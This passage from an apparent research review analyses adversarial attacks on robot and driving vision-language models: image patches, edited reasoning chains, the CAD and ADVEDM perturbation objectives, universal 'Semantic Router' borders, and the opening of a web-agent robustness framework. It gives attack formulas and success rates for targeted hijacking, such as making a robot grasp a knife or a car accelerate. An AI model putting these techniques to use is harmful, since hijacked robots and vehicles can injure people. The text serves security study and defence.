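Action error also seems to be a poor objective for models that don't reason explicitly. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that patches computed from action error overfit to the way one model encodes its movements. They noticed that such patches often come to look like robot joints, and suggest that a robot model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their attack suppresses the image features of the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble an arm's, so the model plans from the wrong starting point.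 Across 12 models the attacker had no access to, it caused an average failure rate of 64%, at least 42 percentage points above existing attacks. Even an ordinary picture of a robot arm transferred better than several attacks based on action error.

Part of the gap in *TRAP* may therefore come from a weak action objective. However, *VLA-Hijack* isn't clear evidence for attacking the output, because a model's judgement of where its arm is also comes before the action. *VLA-Hijack* is also untargeted, and making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a task the attacker chose.

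### New wordings, new models and real tables

A patch that works for one instruction may not work for another. Huang and colleagues tested this on one task by rewording the instruction. The attack's success rate barely changed on MolmoAct, from 72% to 71% of runs, but fell from 67% to 25% on InstructVLA. InstructVLA plans in words, which may make its plans more sensitive to the user's wording.

A single patch designed to produce the same behaviour under several different instructions worked in 36% of runs on MolmoAct, 65% on InstructVLA and 21% on GraspVLA when the instructions mentioned objects that were not in the scene. When the objects were there, it worked in 0.7%, 25% and 6%. A real object that matches the instruction seems to compete strongly with the patch, which limits an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask for.

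Success also fell when the attacker computed the patch on one version of a model and used it on another. A patch made on a fine-tuned MolmoAct succeeded in 48% of runs on that version and 18% on the pretrained version. For InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33% to 9% when the target version also received data on the robot's own state. Both tests used closely related versions, and Huang and colleagues leave transfer between structurally different models to future work.

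Untargeted patches transfer more easily between models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a patch on one model by pushing its image features away from their normal values, and the patch disrupted other models too. They found that a linear map from one model's features explained about 65% of the variation in another's, so a large enough change in one tends to cause a change in the other. That change is enough to make a robot fail, but a patch that makes it fetch a knife has to produce a specific plan, and one model's plan may be a box while another's is a sentence.

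For the physical trials, Huang and colleagues used GraspVLA with a real arm, two cameras and the carrot-and-knife task. With the patch lying uncovered on the table, the attack corrupted the plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. One bad plan is often not enough, because the model replans as the arm moves and the patch has to succeed each time. Large arm movements changed the camera image enough to make the patch less effective. GraspVLA's movements also contain some randomness, and in several failures the model drew its box around the patch instead of the knife.

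In a second set-up, the patch served as a tablecloth with objects on top of it. A version computed directly from pixels succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. A version generated by a neural network looked smoother and more like an ordinary picture, and succeeded in 17 of 50. Both rates are at least as high as the uncovered patch's 5 of 15, but the tablecloth had about six times the area, so the trials don't show that covering a patch leaves the attack unaffected. In simulation, covering the central 10% of the patch reduced the attack's success on GraspVLA to zero.

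A hijacked plan conflicts with the user's instruction, and Huang and colleagues propose a detector that looks for this conflict.

### Editing the reasoning directly

*TRAP* can't fully separate the effect of the false plan from the effect of the patch, because the altered image also reaches the component that produces the movement. Researchers can isolate the plan's effect by leaving the image unchanged and rewriting the model's reasoning before it acts. Several studies have done this with DeepThinkVLA, and their results seem contradictory at first. DeepThinkVLA is a robot model that writes a short text about the scene and the next motion before each batch of ten actions.

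In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced object names with the names of other objects, either in the user's instruction or in the model's reasoning. They ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in the same scene.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
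| Objects swapped | Model's own, from the false instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

False reasoning lowered success by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was correct. When the instruction was false, inserting correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks. The image fitted every task equally well, so only the inserted text could have identified the right one. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of its normal level, but success remained 38 points below normal. DeepThinkVLA's movements therefore depend on both the instruction and the reasoning, unlike GraspVLA's, which followed the plan alone.

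The 20.8 points count failures at the user's task and don't measure how often the robot carried out a false one. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes with swapped reasoning. In three, the robot did the correct task anyway, and in two it went for the object named in the false text. Five episodes are too few to estimate how often the robot follows the false text.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that changing the same model's reasoning had almost no effect. They used LIBERO-Plus, which adds distracting objects and varies the lighting and texture, and ran the same 100 episodes under each condition. DeepThinkVLA completed 86% of tasks with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 87% with the wrong objects in its reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also completed 91% when the stated action was reversed, for example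 from "grasp" to "release". None of these rates differed from the 86% by a statistically significant amount.

The edits changed the gripper commands in 19% to 27% of the edited batches, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the new text. In a larger set of unedited runs, when the robot's reasoning included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly only 9% of the time. It moved the opposite way 15% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining cases. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a robot can state an intention to grasp before its arm has reached the object.

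The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. On LIBERO-Goal, the model can't tell from the image what to do, so a false text can mislead it. In the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, the scene reveals more of the goal, and Trinh and colleagues found that the same object swap caused a loss of only 3 to 6 points. Their original runs lost about 8 points on average over all four groups. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, also reports a loss of about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues used tasks from all four groups in their main evaluation, and with 100 episodes they could have missed a small effect. Even so, their 95% interval for wrong objects allows a loss of at most 5 points, so the difference in tasks may not explain all of the disagreement.

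*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* also attacked DeepThinkVLA through the camera image. The more the attack changed the reasoning, the more it tended to change the movement, with a correlation of 0.44. That fits with errors spreading from the plan to the action, but an image that badly disrupts the model could also corrupt both separately.

Karnik and colleagues got a different result with Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose corrupted reasoning did more consistent harm in *ReasonBreak*. In one scene, the model detected a green light for traffic going straight on but missed the yellow arrow for its own left turn. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with a correct version, the car slowed to a stop. They also trained a second model to estimate, during generation, whether the reasoning would be correct, and used it to guide the choice of words. In 300 difficult scenes, this reduced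 the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Generating four complete chains of reasoning and keeping the best one also made the reasoning more accurate, but the collision rate stayed at 15.3%. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) similarly found, in a human evaluation of a driving model, that better reasoning did not consistently come with better trajectories.

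*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of false reasoning. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version without changing the image, the model's F1 score for navigation decisions (a measure of accuracy that reaches 100% when every decision is right) fell from 72% to 12%. A navigation decision can be as simple as a direction, so when false text names the wrong direction, the model may have little to do except copy it. A model controlling a robot arm has to work out a whole movement from the text and the image, so it has more chances to use the image to override a false plan.

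Training affects how strongly a model depends on its reasoning. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, argues that training on examples alone can't guarantee that the written reasoning influences the action, and adds reinforcement learning to strengthen the connection. The results of Karnik and colleagues suggest that this did not work reliably. If the connection is weak, editing the plan is less useful both to people who want to correct the robot and to attackers. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier robot model, ECoT, in which rewriting the reasoning based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

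Some designs deliberately prevent the written reasoning from affecting the action. Lin and colleagues trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards, and these models performed better than models that reasoned first. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that learns to generate reasoning during training but hides the text from the component that produces the movement. On the tasks tested, it performed as well as a version that could read the reasoning. In both designs, an attacker who rewrote the text would change only the explanation, though a patch could still change the movement through the image.

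## A false chain of reasoning built for a driving model

The attack on the robot arm in *TRAP* needed only one false judgement, because a box around the knife nearly determines what the arm will do. An attack on a driving model may need several. If the model misclassifies a red light as green but still predicts that the van will cross, the car may brake anyway. Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD) uses one altered image to corrupt the perception of the scene, the prediction and the plan together, so that the errors support each other.

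Lu Wang and colleagues introduced CAD in January 2025 in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. CAD is a black-box attack, so the attacker computes the adversarial image on other models. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes CAD as a response to ADvLM, an earlier driving attack that required white-box access.

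### Working backwards from a planning error

The attacker starts with a planning error, such as driving on when the car should stop. They ask a helper model what false prediction would lead to that plan, and then what false perception would lead to that prediction. For the car at the junction, the false prediction might be that the van will give way, and the false perception might be that the light is green. The attacker then combines the false perception, prediction and plan into one description.

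The attacker alters the camera image until its encoding matches that of this description, so the driving model never receives the description as text. This is possible because some encoders, such as CLIP's, come in pairs, one for images and one for text, and are trained to give a picture and its caption similar encodings. M-Attack-V2 did something similar with a second picture instead of text. A written description can include things that a picture doesn't show directly, such as what the van is about to do.

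CAD's objective also contains a term that reverses the scene's apparent safety, so that a dangerous scene looks safe or a safe one looks dangerous. Write f and g for the image and text encoders, t for the false description and s̄ for the opposite of the original safety judgement. In simplified form, the attacker looks for a small image change δ that increases both of these quantities:

- match with the description: cos(f(x + δ), g(t))
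- reversed safety: p(s̄ | x + δ)

The description term ties the image to one false story. The safety term concerns only a general impression of risk, and it can make the model either ignore a real hazard or brake for one that isn't there. Neither term uses the attacked model's reasoning, which the attacker can't compute in advance.

### Results on benchmarks and small vehicles

Lu Wang and colleagues tested CAD on questions about driving scenes, in closed-loop driving, and on small robotic vehicles. Dolphins, in the first row, is a multimodal model trained for driving.

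| Test | No attack | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, benchmark score | 44.88 | 34.67 |
| Closed-loop driving score | 49.29 | 39.99 |
| Small robotic vehicles, completed runs | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

The Dolphins score fell by about 23% in relative terms and the driving score by about 19%. The vehicles' completion rate fell much further, from 72% of runs to 11%. If the runs were independent, a drop this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. One bad decision can end a run, whereas a benchmark score averages over many answers, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean the attack was more powerful on the vehicles.

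### Whether the errors pass down the chain

These results show that CAD makes driving models perform worse, but they are weak evidence that a false perception caused a false prediction, which then caused a bad plan. Lu Wang and colleagues report average scores by task or metric, so readers can't tell whether the bad plans occurred in the same scenes as the misperceptions.

Suppose an attack makes a model misread the traffic light in 40% of scenes and plan badly in 40%. If the misread lights cause the bad plans, both errors will occur mostly in the same scenes. If the altered image causes the two errors independently, they will occur together in only about 16% of scenes. The average scores would be the same in both cases.

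Even a complete overlap wouldn't prove that one error caused the other, because some images may be easier to attack. To test whether it did, researchers would have to give the model the false perception together with the original image, as the DeepThinkVLA studies did by rewriting a robot's reasoning.

An ablation, which removes one term of the objective at a time, can't settle the question either. If removing the description term weakens the attack, the model may be reasoning from the false green light to the false plan. But a description with three false statements may also just give the search more false content to aim for, which would strengthen the perturbation whether or not the model reasons. The safety term is even harder to interpret, since a general impression of safety could change the plan without changing how the model perceives any object.

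A fairer test would keep the size of the image change fixed and compare CAD's description with three equally false statements that don't support each other. If CAD's description damaged the plans more, its chain of reasoning would be the likely cause.

Some tests may have no chain of reasoning to corrupt. If a model answers separate questions about the light and the next manoeuvre, a wrong answer about the light isn't carried into the second question. Closed-loop driving does carry errors forward, but this happens with any attack that changes the car's movement.

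### Changing one object and keeping the rest

There is somewhat better evidence that a false scene has to be coherent. *ADVEDM* (2025) presents an attack that removes or adds a single object in the model's perception and is designed to leave the rest unchanged.

A driving model's system prompt is the fixed text that tells it what its task is. If an attack scrambles the whole scene, the model may perceive something that doesn't fit that task. Its reasoning then breaks down, and it returns an error message or other output that the car's software can't use. The researchers wanted a valid but wrong decision. An error message could still be dangerous in a moving car, but it gives the attacker little control over what the car does.

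The attacker is assumed to have the model's image and text encoders but not its language model. This is plausible because developers often use a public encoder unchanged and train only the language model on private data. Without the language model, the attacker can't calculate how a change in the pixels will affect the final decision, so the attack targets the encoding of the scene, where the effect can be calculated.

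The encoder produces an encoding for each small square of the image, plus one for the whole image. To remove an object, the attacker first finds the squares whose encodings are most similar to that of the object's name. They then solve, with weights w:

minimise over δ: w₁L_object + w₂L_squares + w₃L_rest, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L_object is the similarity between the encoding of the whole image and the encoding of the object's name, so reducing it makes the object less present in the image's overall encoding. L_squares is low when the object's squares have the encodings they would have if they were blacked out. L_rest is low when the other squares keep their original encodings, with each square weighted by how much attention the encoder gives it.

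To add an object, the attacker chooses a patch of background and makes its encoding resemble that of a picture containing only the new object. The attacker uses a picture because, according to *ADVEDM*, text can't effectively insert an object into an image's encoding, especially into the encodings of individual squares. CAD matches an image to text, so it may plant its story imprecisely, changing the model's general impression of the scene more than its perception of a particular light or van.

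The attacker still has to choose the right object. At the junction, the van and the red light are each a reason to stop, so a model that reasons well should still stop if only one is removed. *ADVEDM* therefore works best in scenes where one object determines the decision, while CAD's description can change several facts at once.

The researchers compared their attack with three older ones that alter an image's encoding. The version of PGD they used moves the encoding away from the original, while MF-it and MF-ii move it towards a target. They first asked five general models to describe 1,000 everyday images, then asked three general models and Dolphins for driving decisions on 100 road scenes from each of two datasets. The table gives averages in per cent.

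| Attack | Descriptions: target object changed | Descriptions: other objects kept | Driving: intended decision, Dolphins Benchmark | Driving: intended decision, DriveLM-nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.9 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 |
| MF-it | 83.1 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| MF-ii | 85.2 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| ADVEDM, removal | 76.8 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 80.8 |
| ADVEDM, addition | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 76.3 |

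In the descriptions, MF-it and MF-ii changed the target object more often than either version of ADVEDM, but they also destroyed most of the scene. In the driving tests, they rarely produced the decision that should follow from adding or removing the object. An attack can therefore corrupt perception very effectively and still give the attacker almost no control over the decision. With a robot arm, ADVEDM also succeeded far more often than the older attacks, in 68.8% of cases when removing an object and 64.5% when adding one.

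The comparison somewhat favours ADVEDM, because a driving trial counts as a success only if the model makes the intended decision, and none of the older attacks is designed to change one chosen object. The gap therefore comes partly from aiming at the right outcome and only partly from keeping the scene coherent. The driving tests also used single images and judged written decisions, without a moving car. A real car would get new images as it approached a pedestrian, and the attack would have to hide the pedestrian in each one.

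*ADVEDM* suggests that an attacker who can only reach the encoder should change as little of the scene as possible. It doesn't show that corrupting a step works better than attacking the output, because all the attacks it compares work through the encoder.

### Newer attacks on driving models

Attacks on models like Dolphins still worked in 2026. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested black-box adversarial patches in simulated scenes against Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three driving models with different designs. All three were severely vulnerable, and the failures lasted for many frames.

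*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studied whether a patch made for one of these models also works on the others. Bin Jahlan and colleagues summarise the result as strong transfer, especially between models that share a CLIP-based encoder. Different reasoning in the language model seems to offer limited protection if the models process images with similar encoders.

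Bin Jahlan and colleagues attacked video. Their method uses captions to pick the most informative frames and alters the objects in them. It then makes the encodings of consecutive frames less alike, mainly where something is moving. The aim is to corrupt judgements about motion and order, such as whether a pedestrian crossed before or after a car stopped.

On 85 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the full attack succeeded in 83% of cases on Video-LLaVA, 96.5% on Qwen2.5-VL and 47.1% on Dolphins. Without the stage that disrupts motion, the rates were 57.6%, 64.7% and 37.6%. On Dolphins, the extra stage added only eight successes. As with CAD, the extra stage may have raised the success rate by corrupting the intended judgement or just by strengthening the perturbation.

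The measure of success makes this harder to resolve. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared the words in a model's answers before and after the attack and counted low overlap as a success. The attack could therefore count as successful when the model only reworded its description of the scene, and as a failure when the model changed "stop" to "go" in an otherwise identical sentence.

This may also explain why Dolphins looks like the most resistant model here, although both versions of the attack in *ADVEDM* misled it more often than they misled the other three models on both driving datasets. A model trained to give short driving decisions in a standard form will tend to reuse the same words, even when the decision is wrong. The attackers also had different access, since the *ADVEDM* attacker had the victim's own encoder.

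### Models that reason before they drive

CAD and ADVEDM both came out before NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, and neither attack appears to have a published test on Alpamayo. The closest studies altered the text input or added natural kinds of image damage, and left computed image attacks to future work.

Results on Alpamayo-R1 may differ from ADVEDM's. ADVEDM attacked models with encoders from the CLIP family, while Alpamayo-R1 uses the vision encoder from Qwen3-VL, so an image computed on a CLIP encoder might transfer less well. Alpamayo-R1 also combines several camera views, and a patch in one view may conflict with the others. However, Karnik and colleagues made Alpamayo 1.5 stop by giving it a correct chain of reasoning, so the model's planned path can depend on its written reasoning. A coherent false chain might work for the same reason.

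In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested how closely the reasoning and the path change together when the images get worse. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes with eight kinds of noise, fog and lighting. The predicted path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the written explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. These distances appear to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so they would be equivalent to about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point.

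In *ReasonBreak*, the reasoning and the path were only weakly linked. The type of input probably explains much of the difference from this result. The typos in *ReasonBreak* left the images intact, whereas noise and fog damage the images that both depend on.

Two details of the method also affect the size of the gap. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed, so some of the changes were trivial. They also fixed the random seed before each run, but if the model draws random numbers for the path after writing the explanation, a change in the explanation's length would change those numbers. Some of the movement in the path could then come from sampling rather than the new reasoning.

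The model's path can change without getting worse. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but raised the average distance between the model's path and the one the car actually took only from 2.00 to about 2.06 metres. The heaviest noise changed 53% of the explanations and raised the distance to 2.30 metres. An attacker who wants a crash has to produce a particular bad path, and random damage to the reasoning seldom does that.

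Attacks on the path can bypass the reasoning. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes an attack on DiffusionDrive, a planner that scores a fixed set of possible paths and picks one. Subtle changes to the camera image made the scoring component pick paths that lead to collisions. The attacker only has to raise the score of a dangerous path already in the set, and doesn't need a false story about the light or the van.

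Teymoorianfard and colleagues provide a rough comparison of attacks on the path and on the reasoning within one model, Alpamayo 1.5. In 11.5% of attempts, their search found typos that pushed the path off course, and the predicted collision rate in those cases rose by 10.7 percentage points. In 43.6% of attempts, it found typos that changed which object the reasoning focused on, and the predicted collision rate in those cases rose by 1.4 points. Multiplying the rates gives about 1.2 extra predicted collisions per 100 attempts for the path and 0.6 for the reasoning. The comparison favours the path because the search kept only typos that moved it at least a metre further from the correct one, but counted a change in the reasoning whether or not it made the driving more dangerous.

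In their simulated driving tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues replaced the search with one random corruption each time the model ran. The path went significantly off course in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. The meaning of the reasoning changed in 48% to 62% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% with Alpamayo 1.5. The path may have been easier to disturb in the simulator because small deviations add up as the car moves. In a test of 50 clips, successful attacks added about three or four collisions for Alpamayo 1.

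Typos rarely removed Alpamayo's reasoning altogether, as the stop-reasoning attack did to question-answering models. Even with a search over many variants, typos removed the reasoning in only 4.7% of attempts on Alpamayo 1 and 8.8% on Alpamayo 1.5, and never in the simulator. When the reasoning was removed, the collision rate rose by 2.2 and 5.8 points. Priyadershi and Frtunikj removed the reasoning deliberately by limiting the model's text to a single token. Alpamayo-R1's paths were 11.8% more accurate on average with its reasoning intact, and the benefit was larger for complex manoeuvres. Deleting the reasoning therefore does some harm, but the model can still plan a path from the images.

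## One image border that redirects several decisions

CAD and ADVEDM compute a new perturbation for every image, which is impractical against a moving car because its camera keeps producing new images. An attacker would prefer a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that works on many images and can stay in view for the whole journey. A targeted universal perturbation usually forces the same wrong output every time, such as "accelerate" at a red light, at a roundabout and on an empty motorway.

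Li and colleagues computed universal perturbations, each of which forces different outputs for different scenes. The perturbation is a thin border around the image or a small patch in each corner. An attacker might design it so that a robot outputs "grasp" when it sees a knife and "throw" when it sees a person. The paper appeared in November 2025 under a title about hijacking a model's "decision chain", and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a revised version in 2026 under the title *Semantic Router*.

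Li and colleagues applied this white-box attack to image files, not real cameras, to find out whether such a perturbation is possible at all. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

### Several targets for one perturbation

Suppose the attacker has sorted the images into C kinds of scene and chosen an output t_c for each kind. If M is the model, p the prompt and x_c any image of scene c, the attacker wants a single δ such that:

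M(x_c + δ, p) = t_c for every c from 1 to C

The target depends on the scene, while the perturbation stays the same. To find δ, the attacker minimises:

L = L_target + λL_margin

The first term falls as the model gives each scene's chosen output a higher probability. The second term penalizes mixing up the targets, for example when an image of a red light makes the output chosen for the roundabout too probable. The weight λ balances the two.

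The penalty raised success by 6 percentage points on average but made little difference with only two targets. The choice of pixel values to search over mattered far more. Li and colleagues searched over the normalised values that the model receives, and average success fell by 49.5 points when they searched over ordinary values instead. A failed attack of this kind may therefore be due more to the search than to the model's resistance. InternVL3 was vulnerable even to an older method designed for a single target. With five targets, the older method succeeded 76% of the time with a border and 84% with corner patches, compared with 80% and 82% for the new method.

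### How one border produces different outputs

*Semantic Router* explains the border's effect by assuming that, for each target text, some output of the model's image encoder, φ, would lead the language model to write that text. The border then has to change each scene's images so that φ maps them to the encoding for that scene's target text.

If the scene is treated as a small addition to an image that contains only the border, the encoding is approximately:

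φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + J_δ x

The first term, φ(δ), is the encoding of the border on a black background. It is the same for every scene, so it shifts all the images together into a new region of the model's internal space. J_δ is a matrix that describes how much each number in the encoding changes when each pixel changes slightly. Multiplying it by the scene x gives a second shift, which differs from scene to scene. The search looks for a border that makes this second shift move red lights towards one target and roundabouts towards another. Li and colleagues expect the boundaries between outputs to be crowded together in the new region, so small differences between the shifts can be enough.

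They tested this explanation on LLaVA with photographs of five kinds of object. The altered images formed a cluster far from the originals, with the black image with the border at its centre. Within the cluster, the images were grouped by the kind of object they showed, and each group led to its own target with high confidence. A further analysis found the same pattern in all three models, using two to nine kinds of object.

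The formula is much less accurate than the picture. A scene fills most of the image, so it is not a small addition to the border. Li and colleagues measured the error by fading the scene in from black. On InternVL3, the formula was almost exact while the scene was faint, but the attack did not work then. The attack's loss dropped only when the scene was much stronger, and by then the error was 76% of the size of the true encoding. On Qwen2.5-VL, the error reached 85%. Li and colleagues accept that the formula gives only qualitative guidance at that strength. The clusters are better evidence for the mechanism because they come from the altered images themselves.

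### Why similar scenes are harder to separate

Take two scenes, i and j, whose targets require the encodings z_i and z_j. The border is identical in both images, so it cannot add any difference between them. The encoder has to turn the existing difference between the scenes into the required difference between the encodings. The stretching this requires is:

ρ_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖ / ‖x_i − x_j‖

Let L now be the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two images. If ρ_ij is greater than L for even one pair of scenes, no perturbation can send every scene to its required encoding.

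If the required encodings are 10 units apart, the encoder must double the difference between images that are 5 units apart, but multiply it by 100 for images that are only 0.1 units apart. Photographs of a truck and a mountain differ in most of their pixels, while two frames from the same dashboard camera may be almost identical. The attack is therefore hardest when two moments on the same road call for different actions, which is the case an attacker targeting a driving agent would most want to exploit.

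This condition does not depend on the rough approximation, because L limits the encoder everywhere. However, it can show only that an attack is impossible, not that one exists. It may also be too strict, since many encodings can lead to the same text and the border needs to produce only one of them.

### Results on separate photographs

Most of the tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Li and colleagues computed each perturbation from 50 images per class and tested it on 20 others. In the main tests, each target was a single word, and an attack counted as a success only if the model's output matched the target exactly.

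On Qwen2.5-VL, the border succeeded 93% of the time with two targets, 77% with three, 61% with four, 66% with five and 31% with nine. The rise from four targets to five is probably chance, as the tests used only 80 and 100 images. With five targets, the border succeeded 63% of the time on LLaVA and 80% on InternVL3. The three models average about 70%, which is the figure in the abstract of the paper's first version. The revised abstract gives the 66% for Qwen2.5-VL instead.

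A border that produced the same target in every scene could still score 50% with two targets, 20% with five and 11% with nine. The 66% with five targets is therefore strong evidence that the border's effect depends on the scene, and the 31% with nine is also well above the 11% baseline.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the perturbation. The table gives success rates on the ImageNet test images in per cent. Li and colleagues state the number of altered pixels for the two standard sizes (the 6-pixel border and the 20-pixel corner patches), and the other counts follow from the geometry.

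| Perturbation | Pixels altered | LLaVA, 4 targets | Qwen2.5-VL, 4 targets | InternVL3, 4 targets | LLaVA, 8 targets | Qwen2.5-VL, 8 targets | InternVL3, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 4 pixels wide | about 4,700 | 31 | 30 | 64 | 22 | 16 | 29 |
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 7,056 | 64 | 61 | 81 | 41 | 26 | 61 |
| Border, 8 pixels wide | about 9,300 | 93 | 84 | 94 | 56 | 43 | 59 |
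| Corner patches, 20 pixels wide | 1,600 | 69 | 43 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Corner patches, 30 pixels wide | 3,600 | 90 | 79 | 91 | 37 | 33 | 54 |
| Corner patches, 40 pixels wide | 6,400 | 94 | 86 | 99 | 51 | 58 | 69 |

A larger perturbation usually worked better. Li and colleagues attribute this to capacity, because each extra target is another rule that the border has to encode, and a small border has few pixels to encode it with. But pixel count can't be the whole explanation, since the largest corner patches beat the 6-pixel border on every model while altering fewer pixels. This may be because encoders cut an image into squares, and a corner patch can fill whole squares while a thin border covers only a strip of each square it touches.

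The two zeros in the table also look more like failed searches for a patch than evidence that the patches lacked capacity. The smallest corner patches scored zero even on the training images, where always producing one of the eight targets would have scored about 12%. With six targets, patches of the same size succeeded 61% of the time on LLaVA.

Longer targets were surprisingly easy to force. With two targets of 15 words each, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 83% on InternVL3. If each word had an independent 93% chance of matching the target, Qwen2.5-VL's rate for single words, all 15 would match only about 34% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that once the model has produced the attacker's first few words, it becomes more likely to produce the rest of the sentence. Early errors lead to later ones, as in a false chain of thought, but here this happens within one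 output.

### Results on driving and robot videos

To test similar scenes, Li and colleagues built a dataset called RIST from real videos. It has 15 driving sequences with five scenes each and 13 robot sequences with two scenes each. Each scene consists of ten similar frames of a single event, such as crossing a junction or picking up a cup. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a dangerous action as the target for each scene.

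Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded on 72% of the robot test images and 62% of the driving test images. The robot figure is higher but less impressive, because that test had only two targets and a perturbation that always produced the same output could reach 50%. On ImageNet, the border averaged 95% with two targets and 70% with five, so similar scenes seem harder to attack, as the theory predicts. The comparison is loose because the datasets also differ in the number of training images and the choice of targets.

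The attacks worked much less often on test images than on training images. On InternVL3, the driving attack worked on 100% of the training images and 61% of the test images. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the small training set, and an ImageNet test supports this explanation. A border with two targets, trained on ten images for LLaVA, worked on all ten but only 10% of the test images. Training on 50 images raised the test figure to 95%.

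The gap in the driving results is more serious than it looks because the test images were so similar to the training images. Li and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each video, training on half the frames of each scene and testing on the other half. A test frame could therefore show the same junction, on the same drive, a moment before or after a training frame. An attacker who sticks a border on a camera needs it to work at junctions the car has not yet reached. The ImageNet results are more encouraging for the attacker, since the test photographs showed different examples of each class, but telling a truck from a mountain is a much easier task.

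The border shifts every image into the new region, including scenes outside the attacker's list, and the model may well respond strangely to those too. A car that misdescribed every street would soon attract attention. The attacker could add ordinary scenes to the list with their correct outputs as targets, but each addition would use up some of the border's limited capacity.

### The questions the models answered

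Li and colleagues asked the model by default to describe the image, even in the driving and robot tests. In those tests, an attack succeeded if the model wrote a command such as "accelerate" when asked for a description. A real driving model would receive a different prompt and often more than one camera view, and many such models produce a path instead of a sentence.

The attack carried over to other questions on two of the models. Li and colleagues computed perturbations with 50 prompts and tested them on ImageNet with ten new prompts. Average success was 84% on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but 14% on LLaVA. Li and colleagues suspect that the newer models are more vulnerable because their developers trained the image encoder and the language model together, while LLaVA's encoder was kept fixed. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess.

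One of the new prompts asked which colours dominate the image. With the border in place, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the attacker's text 80% of the time. A model that had only mistaken a truck for something else would have named some colours. The border evidently forces a particular text regardless of the question, which makes this an attack on the output. CAD and ADVEDM instead try to make the model misread the scene, so that it bases its answer on that mistake.

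### A series of decisions and a chain of decisions

The first title promised an attack on a decision chain, in which each decision receives the earlier ones as input:

y_k = M(x_k, p_k, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

The decisions in *Semantic Router* are stateless. The input for each one doesn't include earlier outputs, so the border has to cause each error separately. Removing the word "chain" from the paper's title partly concedes that the attack redirects a series of separate decisions, but the revised paper's impact statement still describes "cascading consequences by hijacking a chain of decisions".

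A border that fails on one frame is still present in the next and may work there. But when an attack needs several particular errors in a row, the first error doesn't guarantee the others, so the attack may succeed far less often than the border does on single images.

Li and colleagues argue that the hijacked decisions could add up and steer a vehicle to a destination the attacker chose. Their experiments don't test this, because the frames came from recorded videos, so the model's answers couldn't affect what it saw next. The paper reports no vehicle or robot being driven. On a real road, the first wrong turn could take the car to a scene the attacker hadn't prepared for, where the border might produce the wrong target or none at all. A changing view could also help the attacker, since a car that has accelerated towards a junction has less time to recover when the border fails.

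A physical border would also have to survive changes in brightness, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

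## False captions and evaluations inside web agents

The border in *Semantic Router* forced a model to write the attacker's chosen text, whatever question it was asked. In a web agent built from several models, one model's output can be another's input, so the forced text may give the component that acts a false premise. Wu and colleagues studied how far such premises spread through agents that shop, search classified adverts and use a forum. Their framework, Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE), traces the attacker's content from one component to the next.

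### The agent as a graph

ARE's graph of components and arrows starts with everything the agent observes on a web page and ends when the agent finishes. Wu and colleagues compared four designs:

- The base agent has only a policy model, which receives the page's text and a screenshot.
- The captioner agent adds a captioner, whose descriptions go to the policy model.
- The reflexion agent adds an evaluator. If it rejects a finished run, it writes a note on what went wrong and the policy model tries once more.
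- The tree search agent has the policy model propose several actions at each step. A value function scores them, and the search uses the scores to pick one.

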